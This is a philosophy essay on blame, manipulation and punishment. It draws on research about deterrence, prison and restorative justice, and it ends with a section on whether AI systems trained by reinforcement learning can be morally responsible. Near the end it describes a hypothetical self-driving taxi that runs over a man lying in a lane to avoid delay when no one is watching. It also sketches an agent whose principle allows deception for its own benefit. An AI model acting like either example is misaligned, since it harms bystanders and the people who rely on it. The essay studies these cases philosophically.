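Manipulation is a particular problem for the influence theories, because on those theories praise and blame are ways of giving people values. Suppose that while Owen slept, a clinic could give him Leah's concern for other people. If blame is justified by making people more responsive to moral considerations, the clinic's treatment seems better than an angry teacher's blame, because it is quicker, more reliable and painless. McGeer would object that moral influence is good partly because of its method, but she would then need a principled way to tell education from conditioning and manipulation.

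One possible way to distinguish education from manipulation is that education gives people reasons. Leah's father pointed out that Sam had missed a party for something he hadn't done, whereas the psychologists simply changed what Sally wanted. But manipulators can give reasons too. Iago persuades Othello to murder Desdemona by convincing him that she has been unfaithful. We could rule out Iago by requiring that the speaker honestly believes the reasons are good, but the test would still exclude much of a decent upbringing. When a one-year-old hits someone and an adult moves her hand away and says no, she can't yet understand why. Parents also have to use some conditioning, such as giving sweets for using the toilet.

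We might instead accept an influence, such as early training, if it leaves the person able to question it later. Owen's parents did badly by this test because they mocked him when he confessed, which made it harder for him to try being honest. But Sally did question her new desire, and she found nothing wrong with it because the psychologists had also replaced the standards she would have used to condemn it. So to judge an influence, a person needs some values that did not come from it. This is one reason it matters whether a child hears from anyone besides her parents.

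Another test is openness, meaning whether the influence would still work if the person understood what was being done to them and why. Ruth's reproach passes, since she wants Martin to understand exactly what she is doing. If she instead told him that every deadline was two days earlier than it was, that would work only until he found out. But an influence can be open without being educational. The fine for late parents in Haifa was completely open, and it gave them no new reason to care about the teachers. The clinic could also tell Owen its plans in advance. If he then agreed, the change would be partly his own doing, but if the clinic went ahead against his wishes, the warning would hardly make the procedure educational.

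No single test is enough, but together the tests distinguish Leah's father from Iago, the clinic and a colleague who lies about deadlines. Vargas and McGeer have their own reason to adopt them, because they want people to respond to moral reasons, and someone who has learned by understanding and questioning those reasons is more likely to respond well in a new situation. Schlick had less reason to do so, because he asked only whether a sanction would improve someone's motives.

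However, a perfect clinic could install the ability to question values along with the values. An influence theorist who still objected would have to say that it matters how people acquire their values, even when the results are equally good. That view is reasonable, but it is based on respect for the person and not on the effects of the influence.

These tests are also better for judging how we may influence people than for judging whether those people are responsible afterwards. Carl's subliminal messages fail the openness test, but he is still responsible for the snacks. And nobody's earliest values came from reasons they could understand and question at the time. If responsibility required that, the Basic Argument's regress would begin again.

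A compatibilist can ask for less, requiring only that by the time someone acts, he has had a fair opportunity to question his values, with some help from other people. Leah had more of this opportunity at fourteen than Owen did, which would explain why it seems unfair to blame them equally, even if both could learn equally fast from a reproach. Galen Strawson would reply that Leah was lucky to have the opportunity, and that how she used it depended on what she was already like. He would be right, which gives us a strong reason to doubt that she deserves to suffer for its own sake, but a much weaker reason to stop expecting her to tell the truth.

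People who shaped someone's values may also be badly placed to blame him. Todd, in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, imagines a God who scripts a deterministic world in which Ernie commits a murder. It would be very strange for God to blame Ernie for playing his part perfectly, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't responsible. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, replies that on that explanation it would be equally wrong for anyone else to blame Ernie, whereas God's blaming him seems especially wrong. King's example is Charlie, who takes his dieting friend Linus to dinner next door to an ice cream shop. If Linus gives in, his family may fairly criticise him, but Charlie is in no position to.

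King's explanation is more convincing, and it applies to ordinary moral education. Owen's parents can't fairly reproach him for the kind of lie they taught him to admire, though his teacher can. Leah's father also shaped her values, but he tried to teach her not to lie. A state that knowingly leaves a boy with violent parents, and later wants to punish the man he becomes, may be more like Owen's parents.

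## Punishment without basic desert

Suppose that Owen, now twenty-three, climbs through a kitchen window one night and steals a laptop and a watch. He already has a conviction for theft. The owner, a widow called Maureen, hears him from her bedroom, and for months afterwards she is afraid to sleep alone. The watch had belonged to her husband. Hardly anyone would ask Owen's old teacher to justify telling him what he had done to Maureen, but a judge who sends him to prison for two years owes him a justification.

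Unlike Ruth's reproach, a prison sentence is meant to hurt. Martin could also ignore Ruth or work with somebody else, but Owen has to serve his sentence whether or not he accepts it. The state punishes in everybody's name, and it sometimes punishes the wrong person. If nobody deserves, in the basic sense, to suffer, the state needs another reason for every month it keeps Owen in prison.

### Four aims of punishment

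Punishment might reduce crime in several ways that don't depend on desert. While Owen is in prison he can't burgle houses, which criminologists call incapacitation. The threat of prison may deter his friends, and his memory of prison may deter him from burgling again. A sentence might reform him by changing his desire to steal or giving him a better way to earn money. Convicting him in public also affirms the rule that people should be safe in their homes, which may strengthen other people's commitment to it.

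Only reform and affirming norms work mainly by shaping values. In Nora's case, they would lead her to give more weight to her flatmate's loss. Deterrence would add an expected sanction, and incapacitation would mean locking the kitchen. So theories like Vargas's and McGeer's, which value sanctions for making people more responsive to moral reasons, give little direct support to deterrence. The aims can also conflict, since a penalty meant to deter may lead people to see the offence as something they can pay for, as the fines in Haifa perhaps did.

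### The chance of getting caught

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from the research that offenders respond much more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. On a simple calculation of expected punishment, doubling the length of a sentence would deter people as much as doubling the chance of receiving it.

He picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In California, Helland and Tabarrok studied people with two "strikes", who faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Even so, the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect from much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia. Lee and McCrary looked for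 a drop in offending in Florida at eighteen, when penalties become much harsher, and found almost none. In a survey of young men, Hjalmarsson found that reaching the age of majority raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. The fifth study, a randomised trial, found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines.

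The evidence on policing is more consistent. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether police are on the street, changed less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter people mainly by being present, which prevents crimes without anyone being punished.

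A Danish policy of collecting DNA from people charged with felonies reduced their later convictions by 42%, according to Washington Monthly's *Where Left and Right Both Go Wrong on Criminal Justice* (2026). Having someone's DNA on file should make it easier to convict him, so actual crime may have fallen even more.

Detection may matter so much partly because arrest itself does harm, such as the loss of a job or the respect of friends and family. Suppose Owen thinks he has a one in ten chance of arrest, and that arrest would do him 20 units of harm by losing him work and his girlfriend's trust, followed by 10 in prison. The expected harm to him from the burglary is 0.1 × 30 = 3. Doubling the sentence raises it to 0.1 × 40 = 4, but doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 0.2 × 30 = 6. If this explanation is right, the prospect of other people's blame does much to deter people from crime.

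### Prison and reoffending

People who have been in prison reoffend more often, on average, than people given other sentences, such as probation, although they might be expected to try harder not to go back. Petrich, Pratt and colleagues (2021), in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending*, combined 981 estimates from 116 studies that compared custody with other sentences. The average correlation between custody and reoffending was 0.079. That is about the correlation you would see if 54% of people who had been in custody reoffended, compared with 46% of the others.

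Judges tend to imprison people who were more likely to reoffend anyway, and not every study can correct for this. In the natural experiments, where something close to chance decided who went to prison, the average effect on reoffending was −0.005. So the evidence that prison makes no difference on average is better than the evidence that it makes people more likely to reoffend. Petrich and colleagues found no conditions under which custody tended to reduce reoffending, whatever the offenders' age or sex and wherever the data came from.

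Some individual studies have found such conditions. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can measure the effect of prison in borderline cases by comparing the defendants of strict and lenient judges. Jordan, Karger and Neal did this with 70,581 felony cases in Chicago in *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions*. Prison caused a large, lasting drop in reoffending among first offenders, but no lasting drop in new felony charges among repeat offenders.

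Huttunen and colleagues used the same method, based on the random assignment of judges, to study 44,611 people charged with financial crimes in Finland. They found that prison lowered the chance of a new charge within three years by 43 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026). In a simple comparison, prison had appeared to raise reoffending by about 40 points. In fraud cases, a prison sentence also made the defendant's coworkers 27 points less likely to commit financial crimes. Incapacitation probably doesn't explain the defendants' improvement, because they served only 142 days on average and the improvement appeared two years after sentencing. However, Finnish prisons aim explicitly at rehabilitation, and these defendants were older, better educated and more often employed than most offenders. Owen is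 a repeat offender with few qualifications, so we may learn little about him from this result.

Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, used about two decades of felony cases in Virginia to separate the effect of prison from the effect of a conviction. A conviction without prison led to a large and lasting increase in reoffending compared with having the charges dismissed. Prison reduced reoffending only in the short run compared with a conviction alone, probably because people in prison have little opportunity to offend. A conviction may increase reoffending because a criminal record makes it harder to find honest work, or because it leads prosecutors and judges to treat the person more harshly next time, but the researchers could not tell which. Since a conviction is the state's formal way of blaming someone, this result is discouraging for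 anyone who hopes official blame will improve people.

### Meeting the victim

A restorative justice conference is more like Ruth's conversation with Martin. A trained facilitator brings the offender and the victim together, usually with their families or friends. The offender describes what he did, the victim and the others describe the harm, and they all try to agree on how he can repair it.

*Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials with 1,880 offenders in Australia, the United States and Britain. Over two years, offenders assigned to a conference reoffended less often, by an average of 0.155 standard deviations. Nine of the ten trials found a reduction, though only one result was statistically significant by itself. The effect is modest, but in the seven British trials the prevented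 crime was worth 3.7 to 8.1 times what the conferences cost. Before the random assignment, all the offenders and victims had agreed to meet, so the result may not apply to people who would have refused. In one Canberra trial, Aboriginal offenders assigned to conferences went on to offend far more than before. Conferences are intended to bring offenders back into a community, but they may not have that meaning for people who have good reason to distrust those running them.

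A newer trial found a much larger effect. Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, followed 143 teenagers in San Francisco who faced felony charges for offences such as burglary and assault. The prosecutor's office randomly assigned 99 of them to a conferencing programme and prosecuted the other 44. Within six months, police had rearrested 43% of the prosecuted group, and the rate in the programme group was 19 percentage points lower. After four years, police had rearrested 83% of the prosecuted group and about 56% of the programme group.

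But teenagers who completed the programme also avoided charges, and the results from Virginia suggest that avoiding a conviction may itself reduce reoffending. The trials that Sherman and colleagues reviewed help to separate the two explanations. In eight of them, the conference was added to the usual process, so nobody avoided prosecution by attending, and the average effect was slightly larger, at 0.19. So the conference itself probably reduces reoffending, though perhaps by less than the San Francisco figures suggest.

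The most recent review is more cautious. Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people*, estimate that restorative justice reduces reoffending by 15% among young people who receive it and by 12% among all those assigned to it. They have low confidence in both figures and rate the San Francisco trial at high risk of bias. These studies also measured arrests and convictions, which do not show whether the offenders came to care more about their victims.

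### Protest and quarantine

Responsibility sceptics can use nearly all of this evidence, because none of it depends on anyone deserving to suffer. In *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), Pereboom develops moral protest as a substitute for ordinary blame. Protesting means taking a stand against what someone did, without resentment and for the forward-looking reasons he accepts. Maureen could tell Owen that he had no right to frighten her, and ask him to admit it. She would be treating him as someone who can understand a moral complaint, so she would not be taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude.

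Protest may not be enough to stop Owen. In *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, Caruso explains that critics think a sceptic has nothing else to offer, because scepticism rules out retributive punishment and the justifications it leaves open, such as deterrence, face moral objections of their own. He and Pereboom respond with an analogy. A woman with a dangerous infectious disease may have done nothing to deserve losing her liberty, yet the state may isolate her if it has to, because people have a right to defend themselves and others. The same right may justify detaining a dangerous offender, even if he is no more to blame for his character than she is for her infection. In *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, Farina, Lavazza and Levin treat Caruso's version as a more specific form of a theory he shares with Pereboom.

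The analogy also limits what the state may do. It may not isolate a patient if a mask would protect people just as well. If it does isolate her, it may not make her ward miserable to teach her a lesson or keep her there once she has recovered. Likewise, it must use the least restrictive measure that will protect people from Owen. If a curfew and an electronic tag would be enough, it may not lock him up. If it does lock him up, it must keep him in decent conditions, try to rehabilitate him and release him when he is no longer dangerous. Caruso adds that public health is mainly about prevention. A state that relied on quarantine and neglected clean water would be failing in its duty, and so would one that relied on prisons and did nothing about child abuse, poverty and bad schools.

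### Detaining people who have done nothing

Rawls's example of officials who frame innocent people to deter crime is a problem for any theory that justifies punishment by deterrence alone. The quarantine model doesn't permit this, because the people framed threaten nobody. But the woman quarantined for her infection had done nothing wrong either. If being dangerous is enough to justify detaining someone, defenders of the model need to explain why the state should wait for Owen to commit a burglary before detaining him.

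Pereboom accepts that detention need not always wait for a crime. He imagines a man who has been given a drug that will almost certainly make him commit murder within a week. If nothing milder would stop him, it seems right to detain him for that week. Predictions about ordinary people are much less reliable. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 young men will commit a serious violent crime, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of those who will and 90% of those who won't. It will identify 9 of the 10, but it will also flag 99 of the other 990. More than nine in ten of the men it flags (99 of 108) would not have committed such a crime.

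This is a good reason not to detain people on the basis of such tests, but it weakens as the tests improve. Many people would object even to a nearly perfect test, because they think a man should have the chance to prove it wrong. A sceptic can value that chance too, as part of valuing liberty, but has to weigh it against the lives of the people the man might kill.

### Using offenders as means

Suppose six months in custody would be enough to protect people from Owen, and the judge adds eighteen more to frighten other burglars. Many philosophers, following Kant, would say that the judge is using him merely as a means. If he doesn't deserve the extra time, it is hard to see what reason he could be given to accept it.

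The quarantine model permits only the first six months. If they also deter other burglars, that is a welcome side effect. In a 2020 article, however, Pereboom allowed some penalties aimed at general deterrence, such as fines and short prison terms, provided the offender can still live a reasonably good life. This makes his theory more practical, but self-defence can't fully justify such penalties, because Owen is not responsible for the threat that other burglars pose. Pereboom has to say that it is acceptable to impose only a small sacrifice on someone for other people's safety. That is plausible, and we accept something similar when the state taxes people or requires them to serve on juries.

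### Detention without a fixed end

A retributivist can say that Owen deserves only two years, so the state has to release him after that. The quarantine model sets no such limit, so he might never get out if he remained dangerous.

Sceptics reply that the measure must be in proportion to the danger. A man who will certainly go on shoplifting does too little harm to be detained for life, just as nobody would quarantine a patient for life because she kept giving people colds. Sceptics can also require regular reviews at which the state must prove that he is still dangerous. In the chapter *Free will skepticism and criminal justice*, Caruso argues that the model can meet concerns about proportionality, human dignity and victims' rights. These safeguards would protect the shoplifter but not a violent man whom nobody knows how to treat, though countries whose justice systems rely on desert also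 detain some such people for life.

The opposite case may be harder. Suppose a man murders his business partner over a unique grievance, and psychologists are sure he will never hurt anyone else. The model seems to imply that he should go free. A sceptic could require him to face the victim's family and do what he can for them, and on Pereboom's later view could add a modest penalty for deterrence. The family might well feel that this treats the death too lightly. The sceptic believes they are mistaken if they think he deserves to suffer, but if they want the state to recognise how serious the crime was, the sceptic needs a way for it to do so without inflicting pain for its own sake.

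### Would humane detention still deter people?

In *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, Smilansky (2011) argues that a consistent hard determinist would have to go much further in making prison pleasant. If offenders don't deserve to lose their liberty, the state wrongs them by detaining them unless it compensates them generously. It would have to turn prisons into something like luxury hotels, replacing punishment with what he calls "funishment". But such places would hardly deter anyone, so there would be more crime and more people to detain at great expense. He calls this a practical reductio, meaning that nobody could seriously contemplate putting hard determinism into practice.

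*Does Hard Determinism Require “Funishment” Instead of Punishment?* (Ferzan, 2011), an admiring review by a compatibilist, identifies points where readers might resist the argument. One is the claim that citizens owe prisoners so much, which Pereboom resists because we owe people in quarantine decent treatment but few of us think we owe them luxury. Another is the claim that crime would become attractive, since most people would hate to lose their freedom, their work and daily contact with their families, however good the food was. Readers might also doubt that a theory's impractical consequences show it to be false, since such consequences would not weaken Galen Strawson's Basic Argument.

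Smilansky has replied that even moving towards funishment would considerably weaken deterrence. Nagin's review does not fully answer him, because its finding that severity matters little is mainly about making long sentences longer. Nagin also stresses that getting caught deters people only if something unpleasant follows. The Finnish results are more relevant, because prisons designed for rehabilitation apparently still deterred defendants' colleagues. Petrich and colleagues also cite research in which harsh prison conditions did not reduce reoffending and may have increased it. So a state could probably make its prisons much more humane without losing much deterrence, although none of this evidence concerns prisons that people would enjoy.

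Smilansky has also called acting on the denial of free will a "dangerous gamble". This is a fair warning against abolishing punishment everywhere at once, but a weaker objection to trying one reform at a time and measuring the results. Quigley would look for the minimum of blame in the same way.

### Hart's fair opportunity

Compatibilists can also defend punishment without appealing to basic desert. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), Hart, like Rawls, justifies the institution by its effect on crime, but he holds that we may punish only people who broke the law when they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. Hart thinks we owe this restriction to each individual as a matter of fairness, even when ignoring it would prevent more crime, whereas Rawls expected the most useful institutions to spare the innocent.

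Hart also explains why people would want such a restriction whatever they thought about free will. The British social scientist Barbara Wootton had proposed that courts ignore an offender's state of mind until after conviction, then consider it only in choosing how to treat him. Hart replied that under her system every accidental blow could lead to official intervention. If the law punishes only those who choose to break it, people can avoid punishment by obeying it and plan their lives accordingly.

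This exposes a weakness in the quarantine model. Under Hart's rule, Owen can find out the penalty for burglary and decide not to commit one. If a forecast of his future conduct determines how long he is detained, he can't know the length in advance, and his postcode or childhood may count against him. A sceptic could fix this by adopting Hart's rule as a further limit on detention, since the rule does not require anyone to deserve anything.

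It is less clear whether Owen had a fair opportunity. He knew that burglary was a crime, he was sane, and he could have walked past the window in the sense that he would have done so if he had wanted to. That is probably enough for Hart's purposes. But Owen had much less help than Leah in learning to care about people like Maureen, and the state that now wants to punish him had years to provide some. Hart's principle makes it reasonable to hold Owen to the law, but it does not make a long sentence fair.

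### Dennett and Caruso on desert

Dennett and Caruso debate the same question in *Just Deserts* (2021). Dennett rejects basic desert and thinks many American punishments are obscenely cruel. But he insists that wrongdoers can deserve punishment in a non-basic sense, as a footballer who commits a foul deserves a penalty. Adults want the freedom to make contracts, drive cars and run their own lives, and others can safely allow them this freedom only if those who abuse it are liable to punishment. On this view, a competent adult who breaks the law deserves the penalty because it is part of a bargain that benefits him.

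Caruso replies that if good effects justify the whole system, the word "deserve" adds nothing to the justification, and using it encourages people to demand more suffering than those effects require. He also objects to Dennett's claim that luck tends to average out in the long run. Abuse and poverty in childhood make later misfortunes more likely, so bad luck often accumulates.

Caruso is right about luck, at least for people like Owen. His objection to the word is less convincing, because it is useful to say that Owen is liable to a penalty and his law-abiding brother isn't, even if the brother is just as likely to steal next year. But the comparison with football makes punishment look easier to justify than it is. A footballer chooses to play and misses at most a few matches, whereas Owen never agreed to the rules and has benefited less from them than many people have.

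### What each side would do with Owen

For the burglary as described, an influence theorist and a sceptic would respond in much the same way. Both would want a fair trial, because the state should not try to reform or restrain an innocent man. Both would offer Maureen a meeting with Owen, make him return the watch if he still has it, and try a supervised community sentence with job training before prison. If he had to go to prison, both would want a short stay in decent conditions. Neither could use the evidence about deterrence and reoffending to defend a ten-year sentence. But the influence theorist would tell Owen that he deserved his sentence under fair rules, while the sceptic would tell him only that it was necessary.

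The two views can differ in practice when an offender is no longer dangerous. Suppose that before the trial Owen has an accident that leaves him unable to burgle anyone, and that he is sincerely sorry. An influence theorist might still impose a real penalty, to maintain a practice that makes other people more considerate. The quarantine model would provide no ground for detaining him, though Pereboom might allow a fine.

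Suppose instead that Owen has seriously injured Maureen and, after five years in prison, is still very likely to attack someone. Rawls's argument about knowing the penalty in advance suggests fixed limits on sentences, and an influence theorist who accepts such limits would have to release Owen under supervision. The sceptic might keep him in prison, despite thinking that he never deserved to be there.

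## Whether values installed by training rule out responsibility in AI systems

Owen's parents gave him his values without much of a plan, but engineers who train an AI system plan what it will pursue. This makes them more like the goddess Diana, who created Ernie to bring about a particular event. If her design excuses Ernie, training might excuse any AI system, however well it could reason. Some philosophers have drawn this conclusion from the manipulation cases, and there is also an argument for it based on how reinforcement learning works.

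### What training does

Most AI systems are now neural networks, which calculate an output from an input using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) describes how developers train them. The numbers start out random. A training program then gives the network random batches of data, measures its error on each batch and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. A language model learns this way to predict the next word, or part of a word, in text that people have written. Training ends at one of what may be billions of fairly good sets of numbers, rather than the best possible set, and the result is too complex for people to understand.

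Developers can train a network further by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a fixed rule called the reward function scores the outcome, and the training program makes actions that scored well more likely. In chess, the reward function might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and for a language model it might give points for code that passes a set of tests.

Unlike Diana, developers can't work out in advance everything the system will do. Søgaard and Stamatiou think this makes it impossible to separate the harms a developer could have foreseen from the rest. But this unpredictability doesn't give the system any more control over its values. Owen's parents didn't foresee the burglary, but that didn't give him any more say in his upbringing.

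### Designed agents and manipulated people

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that a robot might not be responsible, because of how it got its values, even if it had everything that responsibility might seem to need, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on those values. By granting robots all this, they avoid a dispute in which doubters often name something that robots lack and engineers then say they can build it. They compare the robot to Beth, in Mele's thought experiment, whose dean had her values replaced with Ann's. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now have the same values.

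Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing shape people too, but say that the kind of influence matters. They adopt Mele's account, on which a value is not authentically someone's own if she did not arrange to have it and her psychology prevents her from getting rid of it. This can be true even if she had no earlier values, as when a devil creates a person with such values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot is like that person. It can learn a great deal, but its makers have to give it some initial aim, such as maximising a reward function, or it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary because of his father's influence, grows uneasy about the killing and eventually becomes a peace activist.

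The contrast is weaker than it looks. The mercenary presumably gave up his father's values because they conflicted with something else in him, such as pity, and he may not have chosen to be capable of pity. Nobody chooses to dislike pain or need company, and few people could stop. If such starting points undermine responsibility in AI systems, they undermine it in people too. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that a programmer has intentions and evolution doesn't, because they say a compelled value need not come from an agent.

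The mercenary's story does suggest a better requirement, that an agent's starting values should leave it able to reject much of what it later learns. Whether a robot could meet it would depend on how people built the robot. Yet *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) presents its argument as a conceptual point about all robots.

Another version of the argument tries to explain why a company can be responsible when a robot can't. People design both to serve a purpose, and a design works like hidden manipulation because it determines the thing's goals as well as its abilities. But a company has human members, who can change its policies based on values its founders didn't give them. A robot has no such members, and even if it rewrites its own code, its original design determines what counts as an improvement. This version allows an exception if designers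 give a robot only a very general goal, such as making people happy, and let it work out how to do that. Their influence might then be weak enough for the robot to be responsible.

Nobody has said where the threshold lies, and the exception may be broad, since developers train language models to be helpful on almost any subject. But even a very general goal can leave a system with no reason to question it. A robot whose only goal was "Always obey your owner" would be in that position, although the goal applies to everything it does.

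Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Philosophers have answered cases like Ernie's in several ways, and Gudmunsen argues that each answer allows designed agents to be responsible, though some make responsible agents harder to build.

The hard line seems to require the least of designers, because it treats an agent's history as irrelevant. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends it with a story by Greg Egan. Doctors repair the damaged brain of a man called Mark with an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Mark can adjust his own preferences and chooses to fall in love with a woman called Julia. He wonders whether the choice was really his, but decides that everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit. Cyr argues that if people ever act freely,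 their first free acts must come from characters they did not choose. So designed agents can act freely too, and so can manipulated ones, though with less control than most adults. The story fits language models well, since developers train them on the writing of far more than 4,000 people, many of whom have died.

A sceptic can reverse Cyr's argument and conclude that nobody acts freely, but that conclusion would give us no reason to excuse machines but not people.

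Historical theories set further conditions for responsibility. If one condition is a fair opportunity to question one's values, developers would have to provide that opportunity and let the questioning change what the system does. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes what may be the hardest theory to satisfy, on which people like Ernie are less responsible because another agent manipulated them. To satisfy it, developers would have to build an agent without controlling what it values.

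An earlier thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023), was less optimistic about design, concluding that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires and that the most promising approach is to let artificial agents evolve. This would reduce the designers' control, but someone would still have to set the conditions in which the agents evolved.

### The agent that can't choose grapes

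On 2 May 2026, the philosopher Chandra Sripada gave a talk at *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* at UMass Amherst. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he tries to show what makes responsibility scepticism plausible without relying on determinism or on the regress in Galen Strawson's Basic Argument.

In a simple version of his example, an agent can turn left towards some cheese or right towards some grapes. Its reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. At first it expects a reward of 0 from turning either way. If its learning rate is a quarter, the first piece of cheese raises the value it expects from turning left to 2.5, and the second raises it to about 4.4. After many pieces, the value is close to 10 and the agent turns left every time.

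Such an agent might still get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. Sripada's central claim is that it can't choose grapes knowingly and competently, that is, with an accurate idea of what its actions lead to and without making a mistake. If we replace the cheese with something bad and the grapes with something good, the agent can't knowingly and competently do good.

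Sripada also argues that the agent cannot learn to change its reward function, because that function is the standard of success its learning relies on. The agent can discover that a turning leads to less cheese than it thought, but it could not discover that it should have been after grapes all along, because learning only makes it better at getting cheese. Sripada points out that machine learning in general works this way, with a program adjusting some numbers to meet an objective that it does not adjust.

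He thinks an agent in this position is intuitively not responsible for the bad things it does, and concludes that no reinforcement learning agent is truly responsible for anything. This would apply to AI systems built this way. Sripada and some other researchers think humans are reinforcement learning agents too. If they are right, his argument also applies to us, but he calls whether they are right an open empirical question.

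### Scale, chance and better reasoning

One possible objection is that the cheese agent is too simple. Sripada agrees that a complex reinforcement learning agent could deliberate, plan and control its impulses, but these abilities would only make it better at getting cheese.

Adding chance does not help either. If the agent followed its learned preference 90% of the time and did the opposite otherwise, it would sometimes take the grapes, but the randomness would only make it less predictable.

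Developers could also let the agent learn its reward function. In this kind of meta-learning, a higher-order reward function scores several candidate reward functions, so the agent might switch from pursuing cheese to pursuing grapes. But it would switch only if pursuing grapes scored better on the higher-order function, which someone also fixed in advance.

A more interesting proposal is to give the agent the ability to reason about morality and the goal of doing whatever morality requires. Suppose it starts with the principle that it may deceive people when this benefits it. It asks, as Kant recommended, whether it could rationally will that everyone follow this principle, finds that it couldn't, and gives the principle up. Sripada replies that another agent, which starts with the goal of doing whatever its selfish interests require, could reason to the same conclusion and have no motive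 to act on it. This is true, but Sripada thereby concedes that the agent with the moral goal can correct its own moral mistakes. His conclusion covers that agent too, although his argument appeals only to our intuitions about the bad one.

The last proposal compares reward functions with opinions. In Bayesian reasoning, people who start with very different opinions will eventually agree if they see enough of the same evidence, provided nobody started out certain. Agents with different reward functions might likewise converge on the right aims. Sripada replies that opinions correspond to the agent's estimates of what its actions will bring, not to its reward function. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard that makes some opinions better than others, and evidence doesn't change that standard. With enough shared evidence, two agents will agree about where the cheese and grapes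 are, but if one pursues cheese and the other pursues grapes, they can still go in opposite directions.

### Whether the reward is the trained model's own aim

Sripada's argument, like Hakli and Mäkelä's, treats the reward function as the agent's own aim. But the reward function is part of the program that adjusts the network during training, and developers can remove it afterwards. The network keeps only the adjusted numbers, and what it pursues then depends on them. A forum post called *Reward Function Design* explains that agents of one common type judge complex plans by a learned estimate of their value. Training makes this estimate roughly match the reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese, and all the cheese in training is yellow. The agent may learn to pursue yellow things, and in a new place it might choose a lemon over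 white cheese.

Sripada could say that this agent made a mistake, so it did not act knowingly and competently. But that assumes it was after cheese. If it was after yellow things, it did what it meant to do. Sripada is right that the training process can't revise its own standard of success, but the trained agent may have a different standard, and developers could change that standard by training the agent again with a different reward function.

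The argument may fit human beings better, because our brains keep producing reward signals throughout our lives. But people do acquire new ends. Sripada's own example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Nobody is born caring about the Lions, but a boy who enjoys athletic displays and the company of his father and friends may come to care about the team. For Sripada, only the innate basis on which people form such attachments is fixed.

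Others give learning a larger role. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that people's reward functions depend partly on conditioning and on adopting the aims they see others pursue. At the Amherst symposium, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposed that reward signals give people evidence about what is valuable, much as their senses do about other things. On that view, someone could discover that her rewards had misled her.

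This matters for the influence theories, which depend on blame changing people's ends. Three reproaches made Nora care enough about her flatmate to leave him the coffee. If a fixed reward function determined how much she cared, no reproach could have changed it, and Vargas and McGeer would be wrong about what blame can do. If the reproaches did change it, perhaps because Nora already wanted her flatmate's respect, then the part of her that matters morally was not fixed.

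The second possibility is more plausible and is close to Williams's account of how blame gives people new reasons. If so, an unchangeable basis for forming attachments would trap only an agent that could never come to care about others from that starting point, which is roughly what Williams called a hard case. Whether an AI system is a hard case depends on the system, and we can't infer it from developers' use of reinforcement learning.

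### Whether being unable to act against one's ends excuses

Even if reproaches can change Nora, Sripada can still say that before the first one she could not knowingly and competently have left the coffee, given how little she cared. But the same was true of Martin, since given what he cared about on Thursday, he would have stayed at his desk only by mistake. Compatibilists don't think this excuses him, because his caring more about football is what Ruth resents.

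Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether the process behind the choice would have responded to other reasons. Nora's would have, since she would have left the coffee for a flatmate who needed it badly enough. The cheese agent fails their test only because its reward function makes it respond to nothing except cheese. An agent with a different reward function might pass.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) also applies Fischer and Ravizza's account to AI, and holds that moral agency does not require libertarian free will. But it denies that optimising a frozen reward signal is enough, because such a system would fit the functional description of reasons-responsiveness but lack the process that makes it genuine. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own claim that the right functional organisation constitutes reasons-responsiveness, since it then shouldn't matter that a fixed signal produced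 that organisation.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, think that a system can be blameworthy in one sense even if it cares only about its reward. They imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. One dark night it detects a man lying in a narrow lane. Neither its passengers nor anyone else is watching, and stopping would delay the taxi, so it runs him over. A human driver who did this for the same reason would be ruthless, whatever had made him so, and they think the same is true of Tesber. So they reply to Hakli and Mäkelä that we can call an agent ruthless without asking whether it controlled how it became ruthless. By "blameworthy" they mean only that the act is attributable to Tesber, and they do not argue that Tesber deserves punishment.

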